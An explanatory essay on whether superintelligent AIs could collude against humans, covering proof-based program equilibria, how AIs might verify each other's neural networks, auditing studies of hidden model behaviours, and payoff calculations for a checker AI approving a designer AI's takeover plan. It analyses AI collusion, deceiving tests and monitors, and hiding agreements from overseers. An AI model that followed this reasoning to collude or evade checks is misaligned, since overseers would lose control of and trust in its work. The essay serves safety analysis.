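The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the apparent regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then "if Ψ is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is "Ψ is provable", because the system can check its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P, so P is true by the theorem's assumption. The system has now shown that if Ψ is provable, then P. This is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has proved Ψ. It can therefore prove that Ψ is provable, and P follows.

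The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot doesn't act on proofs that its opponent will defect. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and they defend that view with a joke about someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital, with some chance of a wider outbreak. Because it hasn't, it is technically cooperating, but the person would not feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends.

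They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition identifies opponents whose cooperation depends on how the other side behaves.

PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second proof, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires ruling out that Peano Arithmetic proves falsehoods, and Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

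The table gives the outcomes, with the payoff of the program at the head of the column first.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Both cooperate (3, 3) | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates (5, 0) |
| DefectBot | Both defect (1, 1) | Both defect (1, 1) |
| FairBot | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Both cooperate (3, 3) |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Both cooperate (3, 3) |

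A proof-based program whose move depends only on how the opponent plays against it cannot get the results in the right-hand column. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This is because both opponents provably cooperate with the program, and it has no other way to tell them apart.

PrudentBot is probably the better model of the AIs in item 34, because an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to cooperate with an agent that would cooperate regardless.

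No program does best against every opponent, since an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not turn that judgement into a definition of the best program.

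### Programs with limited time

 FairBot as defined cannot run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs.

A practical version of FairBot stops searching and defects if it has checked every proof of up to *k* characters without finding one that the other program cooperates. Andrew Critch (2016) proved a form of Löb's theorem for programs with such limits. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) use it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* to show that two copies of this bounded FairBot cooperate once *k* is large enough. They had asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and about 95% predicted that they would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

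Nobody has worked out how large *k* must be in a realistic case. The mathematician Lionel Levine lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* (2026) and says that a good explicit bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

Searching all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the result doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if the programs tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

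In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues worked out what many pairs of bounded programs do and had a computer check every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal proof. Finding such proofs is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2014, at least for toy programs.

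Barasz and colleagues expected all their programs to have bounded versions, but Critch and colleagues list a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. PrudentBot is harder to adapt because its second test can require a proof that another program's search failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may have to be longer than any proof the search allowed. How much longer depends on an unsolved question in logic.

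### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that can cooperate without using proofs. With some small probability, the program cooperates automatically. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the resulting move.

Suppose both players submit this program and the small probability is 5%. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 runs on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much worse than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

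Simulation has a practical advantage because a program only has to run its opponent, without proving anything about it. This could matter for neural networks, which are easy to run but hard to analyse. Simulation is also much less fragile than CliqueBot, because it treats programs that behave identically the same way. Like FairBot, though, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Simulation is harder to use with more than two players. If each of three programs runs the other two, every run starts two more in 95% of cases, and the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study a wider class of simulating programs and prove results for games with any number of players.

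### Cooperation in larger groups

Critch has also described a way for a whole group to cooperate without Löb's theorem. It rests on a lemma by James Payor, which Critch (2023) explains in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. The lemma is:

If ⊢ (□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*), then ⊢ *x*.

A group is trustworthy, in the sense used here, if a proof that everyone in it will cooperate would be enough to make everyone cooperate. In symbols, this is □*x* → *x*, where *x* means "everyone cooperates". The lemma's assumption is that each member follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that the group is trustworthy".

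The proof is short. Suppose there is a proof that everyone cooperates. Then there is also a proof that the group is trustworthy, because "if *x* is provable, then *x*" follows trivially from *x*. By their rule, the members would then all cooperate. A proof of cooperation would therefore lead to cooperation, so the group is trustworthy. The members can prove this by the same reasoning, so they cooperate.

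In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about eighteen for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. A commenter worried that the members would also cooperate if they could prove that no argument for cooperation existed, which looked self-destructive. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, they can never prove that no such argument exists.

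The forum post *Comparing Payor & Löb* adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because of small differences in the strength of the agents' proof systems. It suggests that Payor's lemma would be easier to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

The argument works as well for twenty AIs as for three, but it takes the group's membership as given. The statement *x* could cover all twenty, only nineteen, or all twenty plus a human institution whose rules they could inspect, and Payor's lemma gives no reason to prefer any one of these groups.

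### When the programs cannot see everything

In item 35, Yudkowsky allows that the AIs may have only a probability distribution over each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs in this position. Each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing, and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with when certain of their identity have a high enough total probability. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

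In a test with eight programs that required 80% confidence and had information about each other's behaviour, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium at a transparency of 0.48 and every higher level, but not at 0.47. The threshold fell to 0.14 when the programs required only 50% confidence, and rose to complete transparency when they required certainty.

The exact figures depend on the choice of programs, and they hold only if the unsolved question about proof lengths has one particular answer. If it has the other, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold. Either way, the results support Yudkowsky's parenthetical remark, because partial knowledge was enough for cooperation in these games.

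However, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. An AI that behaves well in every test and differently afterwards has this freedom. The designer and checker in Yudkowsky's example can collude only if the checker knows something that would be different if the designer intended to cheat.

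### Mutual defection by the same theorem

A program meant to be friendlier than FairBot could cooperate unless it can prove, in *k* characters or fewer, that its opponent will defect against it. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It never exploits another program, because it defects only against programs that defect against it.

Two copies of CUPOD with a large *k* defect against each other. Let P be the statement that CUPOD defects against its copy. If P has a short enough proof, CUPOD will find it and defect, which makes P true. This is the assumption that the bounded form of Löb's theorem requires, so P has a proof short enough for both programs to find, and they defect.

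The argument that two FairBots cooperate also shows that two CUPODs defect, once "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged. Each CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, and both find one. Reading each other's code leaves them worse off, because without access to it they would find no proof of defection, so both would cooperate and get 3 each.

CUPOD also does badly against the bounded FairBot, cooperating while FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured this result, and Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for their proof system. Exchanging the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length and turns each program into the other, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects.

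Even specialists make mistakes about these games. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They pose its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong. If the program could prove that it was going to defect, it could also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. So a proof that it defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it does.

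Superintelligences would presumably not make such mistakes. But the examples show that programs can read each other's code, reason about it correctly, and still not cooperate. Whether they cooperate also depends on what they do when they find no proof.

### Which equilibrium would they reach?

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, of a kind that economists call a folk theorem. Each player in a game has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the other players could hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect. Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can produce any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives every player at least this minimum.

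His proof uses a longer version of the program that checks for copies. The program contains a planned action for each player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. Everyone follows the plan if all the texts match, but if one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the minimum.

The plan does not have to be fair. If one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only 40% of the time, the first gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 4.2. This is a program equilibrium, because the first player would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching away from DefectBot when the other has submitted it too.

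The theorem also covers games with twenty players. Depending on the payoffs, all twenty could cooperate in one equilibrium, while in another nineteen do well and the twentieth gets barely more than its minimum. Even in an equilibrium, ten of the twenty might do better by switching programs together.

Barasz and colleagues left this problem open. They remark that it is easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma than three agreeing by majority on how to split a fixed prize. In some games, proof-based programs have no equilibrium. The post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, a constant-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever mixture of programs one player uses, the other has a reply that wins almost every time.

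There are some reasons to expect cooperation anyway. FairBot is safe to submit because no other program can exploit it, and it cooperates with many programs its author has never seen. Critch and colleagues also argue that players need to understand each other fairly well before they can be confident of reaching any particular equilibrium. Players who understand each other that well could often reveal cooperative programs and do better than mutual defection.

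The most direct evidence comes from Duclaux and colleagues, who simulated populations of their eight programs under complete transparency. Programs that earned more than the average became more common. Mutual defection was a possible equilibrium, but every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% of the populations did.

This is some support for calling cooperation "natural". But the simulated programs meet many opponents and spread when they do well, whereas twenty superintelligences might meet only once. They would have to predict the outcome of such a process and adopt it from the start. None of the eight programs proposes an unequal bargain, so the simulations cannot show whether a population would settle on a fair one.

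Levine warns that mutually transparent agents can reach cooperative equilibria that humans can neither match nor detect, including collusion against the people they work for. The theorems support the claim that such equilibria are possible. But in 2014, when Yudkowsky and his co-authors asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they answered "no, not yet", because the setting was artificial, with a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the computations might be intractable.

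To support item 34, Yudkowsky still needs to explain why twenty AIs with different goals would all choose programs that cooperate with each other, when many other combinations of programs would be just as stable.

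## Whether AIs could verify each other when they are neural networks

FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove its opponent will, is a few lines long, and those lines determine everything it does. Today's AIs are neural networks. A network's program is also short, but it only describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and what the network does depends on those numbers, called weights. Training set these billions of weights through small adjustments until the outputs scored well. Nobody can find the part that determines whether the network cooperates by reading the weights.

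Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this. In item 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of the list last updated in 2025, he writes that people know little about what goes on inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, because the numbers are opaque and the thinking they encode is probably alien.

But the parenthesis in item 35 about "probability distributions over" code requires much less than a proof. An AI would only need a good estimate of the other's policy, meaning what the other would do in each situation that matters to their deal. It wouldn't need to know what the other wants. In Yudkowsky's example, the designer never works out that the checker wants paperclips, and the checker only has to verify that the designer will share.

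### What the checker would have to establish

If the designer offers to show the checker its weights, the checker must first find out whether those weights are the ones actually running. The designer could hand over a well-behaved network and keep using a different one in a data centre that the checker can't enter. Some chips can produce a signed record of the software they are running, which helps if the checker trusts the chips and their manufacturer.

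The checker must then work out what policy the weights implement. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä doubts that much greater intelligence would be enough. Humans have 86 billion neurons and still can't explain the behaviour of a worm that has 302. The comparison is a little unfair, because biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of all its connections, whereas anyone with a network's weights can run it and see what it does.

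Running the network only shows what it does on the inputs you try, though. The important input is the moment when the designer has what it wants and the checker can no longer retaliate. The checker would have to fake that moment well enough to fool the network. Oesterheld's simulating programs avoid this difficulty because their only input is each other's code, which is the same in a simulation as in the real game. An AI with memories and access to the outside world has more evidence about whether a situation is real. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, a company tests its AI with staged opportunities to misbehave. The AI is smart enough to guess that such tests exist, although the company has removed specific mentions of them from its training data.

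Finally, the policy has to stay the same after the deal. An AI that can rewrite itself might do so the next day, or its developers might retrain it. Leskelä describes a subtler trick, in which an AI secretly changes its environment, for instance by starting a second AI that will break the agreement, and only then makes itself easy to read. Anyone inspecting the first AI would find that it sincerely intends to keep its word. To rule this out, the checker would have to investigate the AI's past and surroundings as well as its weights.

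### Christiano's objection

Because of these difficulties, Christiano predicts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (disagreement 23 of 27) that early AIs will have to judge each other by behaviour. He expects them to have the same trouble with their own code, and concludes that reasoning about code won't be important for early cooperation between AIs.

Leskelä also thinks that early discussions of AI safety assumed much tidier minds than current methods produce. She adds that AIs could be worse than people at establishing trust, a point she credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living in groups, while AIs trained differently by different developers would have nothing comparable.

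Yudkowsky's list contains an argument for the same conclusion. In item 31, he warns that an AI which understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive humans, so they can't learn from its behaviour anything it wants to hide. The argument doesn't depend on the inspector being human. A paperclip maximiser that could observe only behaviour would have the same trouble with a staples maximiser of equal ability. So if Christiano is right about what evidence early AIs will have about each other, item 31 is a reason for them to distrust each other.

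Yudkowsky conceded part of this in a 2022 debate with Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology and AI, in the comments under one of Drexler's posts. He allowed that people might manage to keep fairly weak AIs, trained by present methods, from cooperating, but he asked what anyone would do with those AIs that would prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

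Their disagreement about code-reading is therefore largely about timing. Christiano doesn't expect a long gap between weak AIs and very strong ones, but he thinks AIs will greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Leskelä suggests that AIs that would gain from being trusted have a reason to redesign themselves so that others can understand them. Commitments that are impossible for early systems could then become available to their successors, though she cautions that a more elegant design isn't necessarily easier to read.

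### Cooperating above a threshold

Drexler had complained that people were dismissing promising safety schemes without anything like a theorem showing that AIs would collude. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof. He proposed that each AI could simulate a range of minds the others might have, and cooperate if the expected degree of cooperation exceeded some threshold. He acknowledged that the details would be more complicated.

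The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate for such a rule to work. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an honest AI tests the other player and cooperates only if the other passes. Honest AIs always pass, so two of them get 3 each. A cheat always defects, and passes with probability *f*. Against an honest AI, it gets 5 when it passes and 1 when it doesn't, averaging 4*f* + 1. This is less than 3 whenever *f* is below one half, so the test only has to catch slightly more than half of all cheats to make cheating a bad idea.

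A bigger prize makes little difference. Suppose honest partners get half the universe each, a successful cheat gets all of it, and each gets a tenth if both defect. If cheating succeeds with probability *f*, a cheat gets an average of *f* + 0.1(1 − *f*) of the universe, which is less than half as long as *f* is below 0.44.

However, *f* depends on how hard the cheat tries. A test that catches nine in ten careless cheats may catch very few of those that have studied it, and a more intelligent cheat will study it better. If a cheat could make itself look exactly like an honest cooperator, the result proved by Duclaux and colleagues would apply, and only mutual defection would be stable. So a lot depends on whether superintelligences would find it easier to hide their intentions from each other or to detect them. Leskelä calls this a fundamental question, and nobody has a good answer to it.

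A good reputation may not help much either. She points out that when the stakes keep rising, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. An AI that could eliminate its rivals also has fewer future dealings to protect. A long record of keeping small promises is therefore weak evidence of what an AI will do when it could take everything.

On the other hand, distrust between AIs protects people only if the checker has something to lose from being betrayed. A checker with little to lose might accept quite poor evidence. Suppose it believes that half of all designers would keep their promise, and that its test passes 90% of those designers and 20% of the others. A designer that passes is then 82% likely to be honest (0.45 out of 0.55). If dishonest designers learn to pass 80% of the time, the probability drops to 53%. Even that may be enough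 for a paperclip maximiser that expects humans to give it no paperclips, because it loses little by approving the design and being betrayed.

### Reading a network's goals from the inside

Researchers have begun to measure how well one AI can discover what another is hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users too readily, then trained it not to confess. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

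The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format, and didn't look inside the network.

Tools that read or altered the network's internal activity were less useful. Five such tools raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the network's activity in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

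The effect of training against confession matters most for collusion. A stronger version of this training, which explicitly penalised confessions, made the models harder to audit. On models that had learned from examples, it removed most of the advantage of even the best tools. This is a small, artificial case of *f* rising when the other side has reason to hide something.

These numbers don't set a limit for superintelligences. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes failed to use its tools properly or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence, and a more capable auditor would presumably do better. However, the models had only planted habits and some training in not talking about them, and they weren't trying to outwit the auditor.

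The auditor also had a harder question to answer than a colluding AI would. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) distinguishes finding out whether a model has a misaligned objective from finding out what the objective is. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, can help only with the yes-or-no question. Researchers have trained them to detect lies in role-play, strategic deception and harmful code, among other things. A yes-or-no answer would be enough for a checker that only needs to know whether the designer will share. But a probe has to learn from examples, and the checker would have no examples of superintelligences keeping or breaking such a promise.

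*Spilling the Beans* describes training a model to report its own objectives. This training could help two AIs trust each other if each could confirm that the other had gone through it and hadn't undone it since.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. If Christiano is right, people will have better ways to check AIs than Yudkowsky expects. But AIs could use the same methods on each other, so progress in interpretability would also weaken the objection that AIs are too messy to collude.

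### Building a successor together

Two AIs that can't read each other might build a third that both can read. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares them to two companies, which can trade, paying to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, accepting the cost of managing people whose interests differ from the firm's. He suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could do it by creating a new AI to pursue their combined goals. They could agree on its design, build it somewhere both can watch, and gradually hand over everything they own to it.

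This is close to Yudkowsky's second version of item 35, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its blueprint. Its advantage over inspecting an existing network is that each AI only has to be convinced that the new one will give it its share, and can ignore what its partner secretly thinks. The new AI has also had no chance to hide anything, but its makers have, and one of them could keep some resources back.

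If the successor is a neural network, though, the two AIs can't be sure what it will want just from watching it being built. AI companies control every step of training their models and still can't be sure what goals result. The two AIs would need either a solution to the alignment problem for their own goals or a way of building minds that differs from present training. Yudkowsky assumes they have one. That may be reasonable for superintelligences, but it requires much more ability than designing nanotechnology well.

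AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to AI 2027, describes such a case. Three AIs with different goals secretly agree to divide up space, and design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Alignment is difficult for them too, so they are fairly, but not entirely, certain that they have built the agreement into its goals, though in the story it works.

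Earlier in the same scenario, two of the AIs use a cruder solution, combining hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation. Copies of both work throughout a company's operations, so neither AI can easily act without the other.

Leskelä considers a more modest project, in which AIs pool resources to build an arbitrator that has no goals of its own and only judges whether promises are sincere. It would need far more computing power than any of the AIs it judged, and would have to keep growing as they did. She isn't sure the gains from cooperation would justify the resources it required.

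### Merging utility functions

In 2019 Dai argued that AIs could probably coordinate much more easily than humans, for instance by combining their utility functions and merging into a single agent. One objection is that a neural network may not have a utility function that anyone can write down. Dai replied that the AIs could instead isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and have the merged agent maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs.

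Choosing the weights brings the verification problem back. If an AI multiplies every number in its utility function by ten, it behaves exactly as before, but its goals count ten times as much in the average. An AI could therefore exaggerate these numbers, and others couldn't tell by observing its behaviour. Dai accepted that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights. He suspected that AIs whose values can't be separated from the rest of the network would lose out to others that could merge.

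Different beliefs can also make a merger unattractive. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a post from 2008, imagines two AIs that find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility. Each try costs $1, which would otherwise buy something worth 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each would try the safe, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from doing so. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination about a 45% chance, making a try worth only 1.35 units, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this and would rather stay separate. Critch later proposed a way around such cases: the merged agent gradually gives more weight to the goals of whichever partner's predictions turn out better.

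Dai also concluded that if people can shut an AI down or change its goals, it seems unable to merge with one they can't control in the same way. Keeping an AI correctable might therefore keep it out of such mergers, but Dai saw this as a disadvantage, because the AI would be less competitive.

### Copies and relatives

Exact copies, like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, can predict each other without understanding their weights. Each must know that the other is an unmodified copy, and allow for whatever the two have experienced since they separated. But copies probably have the same goals, unlike the paperclip and staples maximisers.

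AIs that share only some of their components or history might still find it easier to trust each other than unrelated AIs would. In Leskelä's example, one AI trusts a second because they share many modules, and the second trusts a third because of their past dealings. The first and third could then make agreements through the second. She expects trust to be uneven, with some pairs of AIs finding it much easier to verify each other than others do. This counts against the idea that twenty superintelligences would all cooperate as a matter of course, though chains of trust could eventually connect them.

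A common origin may not be enough for two AIs to verify each other when one is much more capable. In the AI 2027 scenario, two successive models have the same initial training setup, yet the older one can't follow the internal language the newer one thinks in.

### Treaties and monitoring

Countries make agreements without reading each other's minds, by monitoring things that are hard to hide, and AIs could do the same. In AI 2027, officials consider an arms-control treaty for AI because large data centres are difficult to conceal and nuclear treaties offer a starting point.

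The 2026 sequel illustrates how difficult this might be. The AIs want most of the world's AI chips replaced with ones that can run only Consensus-1, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until other safeguards are ready, governments have to shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres and hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the total. Monitoring AIs is also harder than monitoring countries in one respect, because an AI can copy itself to any computer that can run it.

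Monitoring can't make some deals safe. In one ending of AI 2027, China's misaligned AI cooperates with a stronger American one in exchange for resources in deep space. The Chinese AI has to cooperate before it receives those resources, and by then it may have no way to enforce the deal. It couldn't learn from inspecting data centres whether the American AI intends to keep its promise.

Where monitoring works, it doesn't require anyone to reason about a superintelligence's code, so Yudkowsky's stated reason for excluding humans wouldn't apply. In the sequel, governments sign the treaty and human inspectors help enforce it, but two of the three AIs don't tell their host governments about the part that divides up space.

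## What two AIs gain by colluding, and how they would divide it

An AI that can verify another's promise still has to decide whether the promise is worth more than doing its job. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI designing nanotechnology secretly wants staples, and the AI checking the design secretly wants paperclips. The nanotechnology would let the designer take over the world, and the designer commits to share half the universe with any checker that lets the design through.

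If the checker reports the design, it expects to end up with a share *r* of the universe, counting all its later chances, such as taking over alone or finding a better partner. The designer offers it a share *s*, and *q* is the probability that the offer is genuine and the plan succeeds. If the designer cheats or the plan fails, the checker gets nothing, so approving the design is worth *qs*. The checker colludes when *qs* > *r*.

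The figures here are illustrative, because nobody can estimate these numbers for a real superintelligence. Suppose the offer is half the universe. If *r* is 0.001, the checker colludes whenever *q* is above 0.002. If *r* is 0.05, the threshold for *q* rises to 0.1.

Neither case requires much trust. In the earlier example of a test that most cheats pass, the checker is only 53% sure the designer is honest. If an honest designer's plan has a 20% chance of working, *q* is about 0.106, which is just enough even when *r* is 0.05.

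This calculation assumes that the checker values every part of the universe equally, as a paperclip maximiser would. Another AI might value its first gains most, as a person gets more out of their first million dollars than their tenth. If the value it places on a share is the square root of that share, half the universe is worth about 0.71 as much to it as the whole. The table shows how large *q* must be before each kind of AI accepts an offer of half.

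| What the checker gets by reporting | Values every part equally | Values its first gains most |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 0.1% of the universe | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| A certain 5% of the universe | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| A 5% chance of the whole universe | 0.10 | 0.07 |

An AI that values its first gains most is much harder to tempt away from a small, certain reward. But it is a little easier to tempt if staying honest gives it only a small chance of getting everything, because it prefers a better chance of getting half.

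### Twenty AIs and a single report

Collusion looks harder for twenty AIs than for two if any one of them could ruin the plan by reporting it. A commenter under Drexler's post described this as a prisoner's dilemma in which, if a single AI tells the truth, people shut down all the AIs that kept quiet.

Suppose each of the other nineteen stays silent with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The probability that all nineteen stay silent is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. If the plan then works and each AI gets one twentieth of the universe, staying silent is worth about 0.019 to each AI. An AI with an *r* of 0.001 would still collude, but an AI with an *r* of 0.02 would report, even though it would have got 0.05 if all twenty had stayed silent.

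The result depends heavily on the 0.95. At 0.99, silence is worth about 0.041, and at 0.8 it is worth less than 0.001. The result also depends on whether one report is enough to stop the plan. If people dismiss a single warning as a false alarm, the plan fails only when two or more of the nineteen report, and its chance of success doubles to about 0.75.

The coalition is even weaker if each AI values its first gains more than later ones. Under the square-root rule, a 0.38 chance of a twentieth of the universe is worth the same to an AI as a certain 0.7%, so people could outbid the coalition with any larger reward that the AI was sure to receive.

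An LDT agent would reject the assumption that the others choose independently. If all twenty AIs use the same decision procedure and face the same question, one computation determines what they all do. An AI that stays silent can expect the other nineteen to stay silent too, so silence is worth the full 0.05. It also can't expect to be the only one that reports, because the others would report too. If the nineteen belonged to three groups, each with its own procedure and a 0.95 chance of staying silent, the chance that all stay silent would be 0.95³, or about 0.86, and silence would be worth 0.043.

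As before, this only works if the AIs are in similar positions, because one that expects to gain a lot by reporting faces a different decision from one that expects to gain nothing. The AIs could do without this similarity if they can read each other's code and each stays silent only after verifying that the others will.

Yudkowsky argued less formally in his debate with Drexler that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating than by defecting against each other, it is hubris to think you can get them to defect. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences contains one that would defect, but doubted that this would accomplish anything useful for humanity. His argument assumes that the twenty have found a way to rely on each other. The AI with an *r* of 0.02 has no such way, so it reports because it can't be sure of the others, even though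 it would prefer that everyone keep quiet.

### Are rivals for the universe in a constant-sum game?

Another participant in that debate thought AIs with different plans for the universe had no lasting reason to cooperate. He argued that if each wants to rebuild the galaxy in its own way, whatever one gets, the other loses. They would then be in a constant-sum game and have nothing to gain by cooperating.

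A second commenter answered him, and Yudkowsky endorsed the answer. It turns on an outcome in which neither AI gets the universe:

| Outcome | Value to the designer | Value to the checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The checker gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both AIs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two AIs' payoffs don't add up to a constant, however they are scaled. If they did, the checker would dislike the designer's success exactly as much as it liked its own, so it would be indifferent between both AIs being shut down and a coin toss for control of the universe. A paperclip maximiser would prefer the coin toss, because it doesn't object to staples in themselves and any chance of controlling the universe is better for it than none. Both AIs would also lose if they fought, because fighting would use up resources that either could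 have turned into paperclips or staples.

The first commenter accepted the arithmetic but considered the third outcome very unlikely, because he thought someone would eventually win. He explained that his model treats humanity as a third contender, as likely to join a coalition as either AI, and that he hadn't been imagining people with the power to switch the AIs off.

The constant-sum picture may be reasonable for item 34, where the superintelligences have outgrown human control, but it doesn't fit item 35, where people inspect the AIs' work and a report could get both AIs shut down. Even with a fixed total, two of three contenders can gain by combining against the third, so the constant-sum argument gives no reason to expect the checking AI to report.

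Yudkowsky conceded that if two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one of them might have a reason to defect. He thinks making such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training provides. The first commenter thought it would be easy, since changing a sign turns a goal of maximising paperclips into one of minimising them. That is true of a goal someone has written down, but in Yudkowsky's example nobody knows that the checker wants paperclips.

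The same commenter's stronger objection is that any coalition between such AIs is temporary and ends when one member can overpower the others. He compared it to the Axis powers, expecting that Germany and Japan would eventually have fought each other if they had won the Second World War.

Suppose he is right, and the war between the AIs would use up a fifth of the universe. If the checker has an even chance of winning, its expected share when the plan succeeds falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With an *r* of 0.05, the checker then gains by approving the design if *q* is above 0.125 instead of 0.1. That is a small difference, so the coalition only has to last until the inspection is over.

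It would matter much more if the checker expected to lose. The designer will probably control the first nanotechnology, and if this leaves the checker with only a 5% chance of winning the war, approval is worth at most 0.04 and the checker would do better to report. But with an *r* of 0.001, the checker would still collude if the plan had more than a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding.

The AIs would also gain by avoiding the war. If both expect the designer to win with probability 0.6, they could divide the universe 60 to 40 and keep the fifth of it that they would lose by fighting. They would have to agree on the odds and find a way to enforce the division, perhaps by building a successor together.

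### How large a share?

Yudkowsky's designer offers half, but the example doesn't require an even split. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of working, both AIs are honest with each other, and each expects 0.05 of the universe if they don't collude. Each AI then gains from any share above 0.1, so both prefer any division between 10:90 and 90:10 to doing their jobs. Being able to read each other's code wouldn't settle which division they choose, because many of these divisions could be equilibria between programs.

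Economists call this a bargaining problem. Both sides want a deal, but they disagree about which one. All these divisions are Pareto-efficient, meaning neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

Game theorists have proposed several rules for dividing the gains from a deal. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two sides are in identical positions, both rules give each side half.

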